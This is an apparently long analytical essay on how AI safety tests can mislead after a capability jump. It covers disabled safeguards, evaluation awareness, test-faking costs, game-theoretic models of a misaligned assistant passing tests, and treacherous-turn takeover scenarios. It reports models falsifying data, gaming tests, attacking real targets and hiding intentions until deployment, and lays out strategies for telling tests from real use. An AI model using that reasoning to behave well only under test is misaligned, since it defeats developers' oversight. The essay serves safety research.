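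Turning off a safeguard is, in principle, the easiest way of raising difficulty to quantify. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in a fraction *a* of its jobs, and the safeguard misses a fraction *m* of those attempts. The failure rate is *a* × *m* with the safeguard on and *a* with it off, so the acceleration factor k is 1/*m*. A safeguard that misses one attempt in 100 gives a k of 100. This assumes that the model makes the same attempts in both cases, and that the testers measured *m* on attempts like this model's. After a capability jump, the attempts may be better disguised, so *m* could rise and k could fall.

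In OpenAI's workplace tests, removing a safeguard affected one model much more than another. Testers gave each model computer tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. In some runs, the model also had a written policy, included by default for users, on when to stop and get approval. Removing the policy raised the rate of unintended outcomes from 8.0% to 18.8% of tasks for Sol, and from 3.0% to 3.4% for Astra.

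Removing the policy therefore multiplied Sol's failure rate by about 2.4, but Astra's by only 1.1. If OpenAI had tested Astra only without the policy and applied Sol's factor, it would have predicted a failure rate of about 1.4% with the policy, less than half the true rate. Testers could measure this factor directly on the same tasks, and the safeguard was mild.

A failure with the safeguards off is evidence about the model, but not about the finished product. AISI says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks AISI saw, but that other protections, such as monitoring and isolation, could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A developer can use the result to judge how much depends on the safeguards.

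### Granting more tools, time or computing power

Some attackers will spend more on a dangerous task than a tester does, and new tools may make a model more effective after release. Red teams can allow for this by giving the model more resources than ordinary users get. This makes the task easier for the model, so the developer is less likely to get a clean result. AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power changes both the measured capability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving.

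AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, shows how a limit could mislead testers. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted a way in and that the models' hacking safeguards were disabled. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed, while Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

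If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have missed at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes but caught most of GPT-6.2 Astra's. This would have made the older model look safer than it was and exaggerated the newer model's advance in ability.

A criminal could easily afford $168, so the budget did not make the test unrealistic. Other features of the test were less realistic. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The break-ins show that the models have advanced hacking skills, but not that they could reliably get into a well-defended company.

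### Do contrived scenarios raise false alarms?

With enough effort, a red team can probably make almost any model fail. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised one test to bring out bad behaviour. In that test, a model finds a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. A critic could reasonably ask whether that figure reflects the model or the test designers' persistence.

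In July 2026, during an AISI exercise, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real project. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the setup, noting that the agents had internet access and that AISI had disabled the classifiers. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that they started attacking real targets.

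Willison was mainly surprised by the lack of isolation, but his remark supports a broader objection. If testers remove the safeguards, provide the means and set a task that invites the behaviour, a failure may be weak evidence about normal use. AISI partly accepted this. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes it as saying that "to some degree, our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". OpenAI explained that AISI had provided internet access to approximate a human attacker's conditions, and had disabled the classifiers to measure underlying capability.

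A conservative test is supposed to err towards false alarms, because investigating a harmless model takes a developer some time, while releasing a dangerous one could do far more damage. The case for taking contrived failures seriously has also become stronger since 2025, when Anthropic said it knew of no real cases of the behaviour in its study. The agents in AISI's exercise had real targets even though they were being tested.

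Critics are right that failing such a test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but passing it can be strong evidence that the model is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten candidate models is dangerous, and that the test fails 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. A model that fails then has a 12% chance of being dangerous, only slightly above the initial 10%, while a model that passes has a chance of about 0.6%.

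But this reply depends on dangerous models almost always failing. Suppose half of them recognise the test and behave well, while harmless models still fail 80% of the time. A model that passes then has a 22% chance of being dangerous, more than twice the starting figure. The test is no longer conservative, because it passes dangerous models more often than harmless ones.

The critics are right that a single failure rate from a contrived scenario is not very informative. Testers can learn more by changing the scenario one feature at a time to see when the failure stops. AISI did this by giving Astra clearer instructions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did something similar with a simulated research task in which Astra sometimes falsified data labels. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels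 in 20,000 runs. Results like these give a developer something to fix, even if nobody knows how often the original situation would arise.

### Why difficulty has to be reset after a jump

Red teams usually develop their tests on models they already have, which can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each independently fails on a random 5% of 1,000 prompts. If the red team keeps the 50 prompts that the old model failed, the new model would fail on only two or three of them and appear about 20 times safer.

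In OpenAI's tests of resistance to harmful requests, attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected those models to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This helps to show that Astra's training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but the comparison is still biased in Astra's favor. To remove that bias, the red team has to search again for prompts that defeat Astra itself.

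Like capability tests, red-team tests can become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good models. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do so well on them. In another test, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. Even when a model still fails sometimes, testers may need many more runs to see it happen. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no failures.

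A temptation can also stop working because the model has become more capable. OpenAI's honeypot puts pressure on a model because the assigned problem is nearly impossible. A candidate that could solve the problem honestly would not need the forbidden route, so its good behavior would be little evidence of what it does when it gets stuck. Testers would have to find problems that were beyond the candidate too, and after a large jump they may not have any. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models had solved it by the start of December.

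As a precaution, testers can prepare harder levels in advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes hacking challenges graded from Easy to Elite. Astra improved substantially on the first three levels, but neither it nor the comparison model solved an Elite challenge, so the test could still register a further jump.

Making the task harder doesn't help if the candidate can tell it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding jobs, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The candidate may recognize a honeypot as a trap even if its predecessor took it for a careless mistake.

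Once the red team changes the test, the candidate's score can't be compared with its predecessor's old score, so the developer has to run both models on the new version. The red team also needs attackers good enough to find the candidate's faults. After a capability jump, the strongest attacker available may be another copy of the candidate, which nobody has tested yet.

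## Can a more capable model tell the test from the real thing?

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a harder test won't expose its bad behaviour unless the model fails to recognise it as a test. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode until the test ended, so a longer test in the same laboratory would have revealed little about the cars' emissions on the road.

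A model can come to behave differently in tests without scheming. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved simple digital organisms and tried to keep them from replicating too fast. The researchers checked the replication rate only in certain episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. The organisms couldn't reason about being tested, but selection had removed those that replicated fast during the checks. Training could in principle produce the same pattern in an AI model.

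### Noticing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure because a model that notices a test may not mention it or change its behaviour. Testers mostly count mentions, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

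OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) acknowledges that more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests. Test results may therefore overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists some of the clues: inconsistent tool results, made-up data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

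Some of this awareness comes from training unrelated to safety. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied a part of their o3 model's training that aimed only to make it more capable. During that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training used alignment tests. The researchers suspect that reasoning about graders and monitors helps earn reward in general, so more training of this kind may keep producing this reasoning.

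A fall in mentions of grading or oversight is hard to interpret. In one of the same tests, the model has to record readings that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify them. At the end of the capability training, it reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about grading or oversight. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which.

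Anthropic has looked for cases where its models are aware of being tested but don't say so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

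cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The choice might have been to abandon a sabotage attempt, or only to word a reply more carefully. Without knowing which, readers can't tell how far to discount Anthropic's favourable findings. Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. As *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts, it saw so much awareness that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

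### What happens when awareness goes up or down

The most direct way to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to change that awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. OpenAI and Apollo did this in a study published in September 2025. They had trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about rules against deception before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that this training reduced deceptive behaviour from around 13% to 0.4%.

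The training also made both models more likely to mention being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini, according to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*. Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and less common when they added it.

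So some of the improvement probably came from the models behaving better because they knew they were being tested. But after training, o3 mentioned being tested in only 4.5% of samples, while deceptive behaviour had fallen by more than 12 percentage points. Even if this awareness had prevented a deceptive act in every one of those samples, it would explain only about a third of the fall. Awareness that the models didn't mention could explain more.

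Sensitivity to being tested may also appear suddenly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a honeypot where they could cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a developer who had found that telling Fable 5.1 about the test barely changed its behaviour would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

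Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour at similar moments in real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

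The models seem to have failed because they misjudged what the test was for. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as a planted instruction. To check this, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the right objective raised their scores substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered them.

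This is compatible with peralice's result, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured. It also means awareness can raise or lower the acceleration factor k. Here, awareness accidentally made the test harder than deployment. A more capable model would probably guess the objective correctly more often, so its score could rise without any change in how it treats warnings in deployment. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and all six models came from one company.

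### A test has to be harmless

Better staging can remove clues such as inconsistent files. But some researchers argued in 2026 that no amount of staging can remove what they call the *safe-to-dangerous shift*, which is that real harm is possible in deployment but must be impossible in a test.

If a capable model can reliably distinguish a test from deployment, the test can't provide evidence that the model won't do anything catastrophic. A developer can't responsibly give a model it doesn't trust the means to cause a catastrophe just to see whether it does, so the test has to limit what the model can affect. Deployment can't have all the same limits, because a model that can't affect anything isn't useful. A capable enough model can therefore recognize deployment by checking whether it could do real harm, however realistic the test looks.

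The model doesn't need to answer correctly every time. It only needs to recognise some dangerous situations that are also good opportunities to misbehave.

The premises show that a test always differs from real use, but not that the model can always see the difference. If a model sends an email, the confirmation it gets looks the same whether or not anyone received the email. The model finds out only if something comes back, such as a reply. Testers can fake one reply fairly easily, but faking the results of a month's work in a large company is much harder.

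Current models can also fail to tell a test from the real thing, as OpenAI's models did when they mistook real surroundings for simulated ones. This is hardly reassuring, since the harm was real. The researchers who make the argument accept that AI systems aren't arbitrarily intelligent. They hope to put an upper limit on a model's awareness and then make the tests realistic enough.

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure a model's awareness of being tested. A developer could build one environment that looks like a test and another that looks like deployment, then compare the model's behaviour in each. But both environments have to be harmless, so a clever model could correctly identify both as tests and behave well in both.

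In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested making the two environments easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment. If the model failed at the easier task, it should fail at the harder one too. The reader acknowledged, and one of the researchers agreed, that this mostly replaced one problem with another, because the developer would have to know how hard the real distinction is. A single overlooked sign, such as a date a year later than any in the tests, could make the real distinction trivial. Another reader proposed running increasingly realistic tests to find the point at which the model stops noticing. A sufficiently deceptive model could anticipate this and pretend to stop noticing early.

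### What would this cost to fake?

In the 2026 essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Vojta Kovařík, first author of the 2025 paper, argues that a model could judge whether it is being tested by estimating how much its situation would cost to fake. It may not need proof that it could do harm. The essay assumes a capable model that has goals its developers would reject, plans ahead, and knows roughly how developers test AI. Such a model would behave well by default and act on its own goals only if faking the opportunity would cost more than any tester would plausibly spend.

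A tester can write a message in about a minute claiming that they control a country's nuclear weapons and offering to make the model ruler of the world, so a model that receives one should assume it's a test. But to fake a cyber-espionage operation in which the model has unrestricted internet access and chooses its own targets, testers would have to fake every system it might look at, including the documents, passwords and private messages, and keep them all consistent.

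Testers will find it hard to fake even the date if the model can browse the web freely. Changing every mention of the date isn't enough if online shops are advertising Christmas gifts when it is supposed to be July. Some websites also publish cryptographically signed timestamps, which would be practically impossible to forge.

The work of keeping a simulated deployment consistent grows faster than the number of facts in it. Ten facts form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 100 facts form 4,950. The tester has to keep every pair consistent, because the model needs to find only a few contradictions to recognize the test.

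The essay's central conjecture is that powerful models will predictably end up in situations that are too expensive to fake, because companies build them for important work that needs a lot of real information. If so, a model could plan from the start to behave well in every test and wait for such a situation. Vojta acknowledges there is no formal proof. The argument doesn't apply to a model that misbehaves on impulse or through incompetence, which ordinary tests can still catch.

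One commenter objected that the model can't be sure what year it is, because testers in 2032 might train a model only on data up to 2026 and have much cheaper ways to build a convincing world. The reply was that a model that sees an apparent chance to take over would conclude it is either a real chance in 2028 or a test in 2032. If the model acts on such chances and the real one comes first, it will have taken over by 2032, and the test will never happen. This reasoning only works if a real chance arises and the attempt succeeds, so it is much less persuasive for a model that isn't confident of either.

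The same commenter suggested generating the environment as the model explores it, and rewinding whenever the model notices a contradiction. Vojta replied that in a complicated situation, a smart model would keep noticing flaws, some of them in much earlier events, and that the testers sometimes wouldn't know what had made it suspicious. Eventually, the testers would find it less work to build much of the environment properly.

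Another commenter thought a model trying to find out whether it was being tested might reveal this by looking for more information than its task required. Extra searching could expose the model on simple tasks, but a hard task requires so much information that the model would come across the evidence while doing the work.

However, Kovařík and colleagues point out that more capable AI will help testers build realistic scenes as well as help models recognise them as tests. They consider it an open question which side will improve faster. A capability jump probably favours the model at first, because testers still have only the older models to help them.

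### Modelling the test as a game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what passing a test proves about a model that plans ahead. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never deliberately writes insecure code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, meaning here that it has the goal of planting security flaws in customers' code.

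If a misaligned assistant planted a flaw in 1% of its tasks, whether or not it was being tested, it would almost never pass 1,000 tests. Passing them all would reduce the odds that it was misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can always recognise a test, it will withhold the flaws and pass every time, so the odds will stay even.

Suppose instead that the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use at all. It then has to plant flaws with the same probability p in both. A higher p means more flaws after release but a lower chance of being released. The expected number of flaws after release is highest when p is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the assistant has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about 10 flaws after release. A pass leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned, far higher than 1 in 20,000.

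With 10,000 tests, the model's best rate of planting flaws would fall to about 1 in 10,000. It would still have a 37% chance of passing but would plant only about one flaw. So when a model can't recognise tests, adding more limits the damage but doesn't make a misaligned model more likely to be caught.

The result changes completely if real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real. Let q be the share of real uses with such a sign, and suppose that no test has one. The assistant can safely plant a flaw whenever it sees the sign. If it also plants flaws with probability p when it doesn't, the number it can expect to plant after N tests is

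(1 − p)ᴺ × 10,000 × [q + (1 − q)p].

When q is greater than 1/(N + 1), this is highest at p = 0. So with 1,000 tests, the assistant does best by waiting for a sign if more than about one real use in 1,000 has one. If one use in 100 has a sign, it will pass every test and then plant about 100 flaws. Adding tests lowers the threshold. With 10,000 tests, waiting is best even if only about one use in 10,000 has a sign.

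If unmistakable signs appear only in tests, and only in some of them, an assistant that sees no sign has some reason to think the situation is real. It may then misbehave in a test that happened to lack a sign, and be caught. An obvious clue in some tests may therefore be less dangerous for a developer than an obvious clue in deployment.

These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. The models also assume that testers recognise every planted flaw. If the assistant can make planted flaws look like honest mistakes, it can plant them freely in both tests and real use.

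### Harder scenes are easier to recognise

It is difficult to make a test both realistic and harder than real use. According to the comparison in OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, targeted tests can reach very rare behaviour but may contain obvious clues that they are tests, while replayed conversations contain few such clues but miss rare risks.

Even if the staging were perfect, an agent could still suspect a test, because red teams make tests harder by including rare situations far more often than they occur in real use. Suppose an agent finds an unguarded administrator password, along with a good reason to use it, in one real job in a million, while a red team puts such a password in one test job in 100. Finding the password then multiplies the odds that the job is a test by 10,000. If the agent started out thinking that one job in 1,000 was a test, it should now think the odds are about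 10 to 1 in favor of this one being a test.

This doesn't necessarily ruin the test. If the agent can't distinguish a planted password from a real one, it will be just as suspicious of a real one and leave that alone too. Vojta therefore separates evaluation awareness from *deployment awareness*, the ability to recognise real use as real. A model that is occasionally certain it isn't being tested is much more dangerous than one that suspects a test everywhere.

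Some ways of making a test harder give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Switching off a classifier the model can't see gives it none, while a scene in which every honest option fails and the model learns a secret at just the right moment gives it several. Such a scene may also resemble ones the model has read about in published research.

### Testing on real work

Vojta thinks the most promising remedy is to test models on work the tester really does. To test whether a model would sabotage the development of its successor, an academic would have to invent an AI company, whereas a real AI company could run the test far more easily and convincingly because it already has the data, staff and projects.

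The testers still have to keep the work from having real consequences. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model would give sabotaged advice on a grant proposal. If the researcher has already submitted the real proposal, the model may detect that the deadline has passed or find the confirmation email. Hiding these clues is manageable for a proposal, but for a large project it could take as much work as building a fake from scratch.

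Some designers claim to have largely solved the realism problem for particular tests. Ivanov reports that he made a set of scheming tests that can't be distinguished from production data. That is his own assessment, and a much more capable model may recognise tests that current models can't.

Even if it can't tell tests from real use, a model could also misbehave at random with some small probability. If one perfectly realistic test precedes every real use, the model is about as likely to be caught in a test first as to do harm first. With ten tests for every use, it is about ten times as likely to be caught first. Few developers could run that many tests for every important job, and the model could misbehave on the kinds of job they rarely test.

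### Asking people to spot the fakes

Research on the safe-to-dangerous shift has also proposed using human red-teaming to estimate the upper limit of a model's ability to recognize a test. If skilled people look for signs of a test and find none they could rely on, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. One advantage of using people is that they have no reason to hide what they notice, whereas a misaligned model might.

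The limit applies only to models of roughly human ability, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves many strategies open. A model may be better than people at spotting some signs of a test even if it is worse at most tasks. It might notice that response times or file dates follow an unusual pattern, or that nothing on the internet resembles its own writing style, which would suggest that nobody has released it yet. After a large jump, if human testers failed to find a clue, that would be weak evidence that the candidate couldn't find one.

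### Inspecting the model's internal states

If testers can find the internal activity that corresponds to a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Suppression may also make the model less capable, which could itself change its behaviour, so Anthropic compared the effect with that of random changes to the model's internal activity. In a discussion of this work on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one participant thought careful controls could separate the two effects. Another doubted that developers would use the method widely, since Anthropic hadn't rerun all its alignment tests with test awareness suppressed.

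The method also has to find the right activity. Testers can check that their tools detect suspicion in known tests, but they can't observe an unreleased model in deployment, so they don't know what activity would show that it is certain a situation is real. Vojta adds that if developers could reliably read what a model was thinking, they could check its goals directly and would need behavioural tests less. But a tool could become able to detect suspicion before it could reveal goals. Kovařík and colleagues think such tools may be harder for a model to deceive than a standard benchmark.

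### Keeping the model ignorant

Another approach is to withhold what the model needs to recognise a test. If testers cut off the internet only during tests, internet access becomes a sign of deployment. The developer would have to apply the same restrictions in real use, for example by giving the model only the information its task requires and hiding names and dates. Vojta thinks this is worth trying but doubts that it will work for the most important jobs, because they need the most information, just as a model can't do someone's taxes without knowing their income.

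Adding flaws to deployment so that it resembles a test doesn't help much either. Developers can add only the flaws they have thought of, and they can't safely corrupt information that matters. For example, a self-driving car with deliberate glitches in its cameras might crash. The model could therefore still recognize a test by ignoring the unimportant details and looking for flaws in the important ones.

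A developer could instead explain the problem to the model and ask it not to investigate whether it is being tested. The model would also be asked to report if it found out by accident. Breaking either rule would count as a warning sign. Vojta sees merit in this, but some tasks reveal so much that even a well-behaved model couldn't avoid finding out. The developer would also have to take the warnings seriously even if it had a strong financial reason to release the model.

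Jacob Cannell proposed the most thorough version in 2022, in *LOVE in a Simbox is All You Need*. He would train and test AI agents inside a closed simulated world that contains no information about computers, AI or the people running the simulation. An agent that has never heard of computers has little reason to suspect that it is inside one, so testers could observe how it treats the other inhabitants when it has power over them.

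This is close to the opposite of how companies train language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, including published research on how to test them. A company could use the same methods to train a separate model that is ignorant of the real world, and its behaviour would be some evidence about what those methods produce. But customers want a model that knows about the real world, and that would not be the same model that passed the test.

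## Does a pass carry over to a model that could do irreversible harm?

If the candidate can't tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is evidence of how it would behave in similar real situations. But tests have to be harmless, so the candidate only ever passes them in situations where it couldn't do irreversible harm, whether or not it knew that. The developer still has to judge whether a model that behaves well with little power will behave well with a lot.

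### The case for doubt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument for doubting that a pass carries over in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A developer might confine an AI and release it only if it cooperates. Bostrom argued that an AI with harmful goals would also cooperate while it was weak, because people would otherwise shut it down. He called the point at which a stronger AI stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*.

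The turn can happen without deception. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by being useful. Once it is capable enough, it may find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. While weak, this AI would pass every behavioural test, even if it didn't know it was being tested, because the harmful option wasn't available yet.

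Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar line in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Before* the line, an AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. *After* it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could first make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town. He might behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

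Testers could try to get round this by tricking a weaker AI into thinking it has a real chance to seize power. According to the supplement, the result would apply only to an AI "dumb enough to be fooled". Being told that you have a weapon is also different from having built one and knowing in detail how it works. To apply the result to a smarter AI that really could seize power, the developer needs a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody can safely test that theory on such an AI.

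A theory with a great deal of evidence behind it can still fail in new conditions. In the supplement's thought experiment, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's laws would have a huge record of successful predictions and little warning beyond small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They would still fail, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light.

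On the other hand, a commenter on Barak's post pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between the test and real use is a reason to expect failure only if someone can explain why that difference matters.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer has to use a model's behaviour in safe situations to predict its behaviour in dangerous ones, and can't try again after a full loss of control. Carlsmith doesn't think such predictions are always hard. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. The model also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every possible one.

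Carlsmith lists five things that make the problem harder with AI:

- Developers may be unable to judge whether a model is behaving well even in safe tests, for example if it takes thousands of complicated actions.
- They may be able to see bad behaviour without being able to correct it, as they still can with users who trick models into breaking rules.
- They may have no access to the situations they need, such as tasks that take many months.
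- The model may be working against them.
- They don't understand its internal workings well.

As a model becomes more capable, it has dangerous options in more situations. For example, a model with strong enough hacking skills might be dangerous to run on most available computer systems. After a large capability jump, the developer could have very few safe ways to study the abilities it is most worried about.

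Carlsmith is more hopeful about the amount of evidence developers could collect. They can put a model in an enormous variety of safe situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat this throughout training, which nobody could do with a person. He thinks that if a model follows instructions in safe situations and isn't faking, making sure it also follows them in dangerous ones becomes much easier. He adds that a developer who succeeds the first time will have to succeed again with later models, but will have some evidence that the method works and a powerful model to help.

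### The case for gradual change

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* and the discussion below it, Barak rejects the idea of a single line between before and after. He agrees that the world may come to depend on AI so deeply that every model turning malicious at once could cause human extinction. But he expects developers to see many failures of increasing size before any such point.

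He answers the dictator example by imagining many Bobs. Early Bobs do the work of interns, and later ones manage teams. One later Bob might really be the mayor of a town, and another might run a province. The sceptics would be right only if all these Bobs hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else they did.

Barak applies this to propensities as well as capabilities. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually, if at all, from one model to the next. For there to be no warning, some model would have to develop covert goals, care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and wait several generations for one of them to act. It would have to wait even if it already controlled a medium-sized company and could pursue its goals there.

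He also thinks bad behaviour is less mysterious than the book suggests, because developers can often trace it to something in training, such as rewarding a model for pleasing users or for passing coding tests.

The incidents of 2026 partly support Barak. The break-in at Hugging Face and Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's project were serious but fell far short of catastrophe, and they are good evidence that reckless models fail early. But the agents involved seem to have been pursuing their immediate task, not waiting for a better opportunity, so the incidents are weak evidence about a model that would wait.

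Early failures also help only if people respond to them. Barak accepts that humanity could have many chances to get safety right and waste them all. Some commenters thought this was already happening, because companies were patching individual failures without addressing the underlying problem.

A capability jump weakens Barak's argument more directly, because the argument relies on small steps between models. In the book's story, an AI becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak thinks this run adds too little to the AI's earlier training to ruin an alignment method that had worked until then. He agrees that a new and larger training run can make things worse, but expects developers to notice if they keep measuring. After a jump, though, developers may have a much more capable model without ever having observed one of intermediate capability.

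### Learning only from the models that get caught

Another commenter described how warnings could stop even if progress were smooth. Suppose that any model above capability level X can reliably hide harmful intentions, and that AI becomes able to take over at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study models with harmful intentions only below X, but their remedies have to work up to Y. Models that are bad at hiding their intentions may also differ from models that are good at it, just as burglars who get caught may not be typical of burglars.

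Studying models just below X is an incomplete answer, because testers can miss misbehaviour. If a model schemes in a share *s* of runs and testers catch a share *d* of those, they observe a rate of *s* × *d*. Suppose they catch scheming in 40 of 1,000 runs before a round of training and in 4 of 1,000 afterwards. The model may be scheming a tenth as often, or it may be scheming as often as before and getting caught a tenth as often.

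One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming expects this to happen by default. Companies have good commercial reasons to train against the misbehaviour they can see, whether or not they fix its cause. The observed rate of misbehaviour would then fall to zero, which would look like progress. Barak still thinks researchers can learn something useful from current and upcoming models, even if they learn that the problem is growing and they have no good solution.

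The medium-sized disaster that is supposed to warn everyone might not happen either. A model capable of causing one could predict that people would respond by shutting it down. If developers were using it to write training data for its successors, it might try to pass on its goals that way instead. It would do this only if it cared about what its successors did, and it would succeed only if the developer didn't notice. Researchers could make the problem easier to study by creating schemers that don't share goals with other models. These schemers would have less reason to wait, so they might take more risks or accept a deal to reveal themselves.

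Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the model is working against its testers. If it isn't, gaining power is like many other changes in circumstances, and experience with smaller amounts of power should be useful. But if the model is working against its testers, developers may stop seeing failures just as the failures become more dangerous.

Even without an adversary, many things could change at once. One sceptic imagines two dozen changes between the period when failures are survivable and the period when they aren't. In this scenario, developers see early signs of 12 changes and anticipate another six, but the last six surprise them, and a third of their safety measures stop working. Whether this is a disaster depends on how many of the measures have to work. Suppose there are three, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working. The whole system has about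 a 30% chance of holding if it needs all three, and about a 96% chance if any one is enough. Several monitors that can each trigger a shutdown are closer to the second case, provided that they don't all miss the same failures.

### A model with a threshold

The plan to trick a copy of an AI into an early takeover attempt, from a reply to Barak's post, is based on a simple model of when the AI would act. The model uses Nina Panickssery's point that an AI's chance of a successful takeover can rise gradually. In this model, the chance is 1% on day 1, 2% on day 2, and so on. The AI estimates its chance accurately and makes an all-out attempt as soon as the estimate reaches 23%.

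Gradual progress in capabilities doesn't guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. An AI whose capabilities grow by the same small amount every day could behave perfectly for 22 days and then try to take over on day 23.

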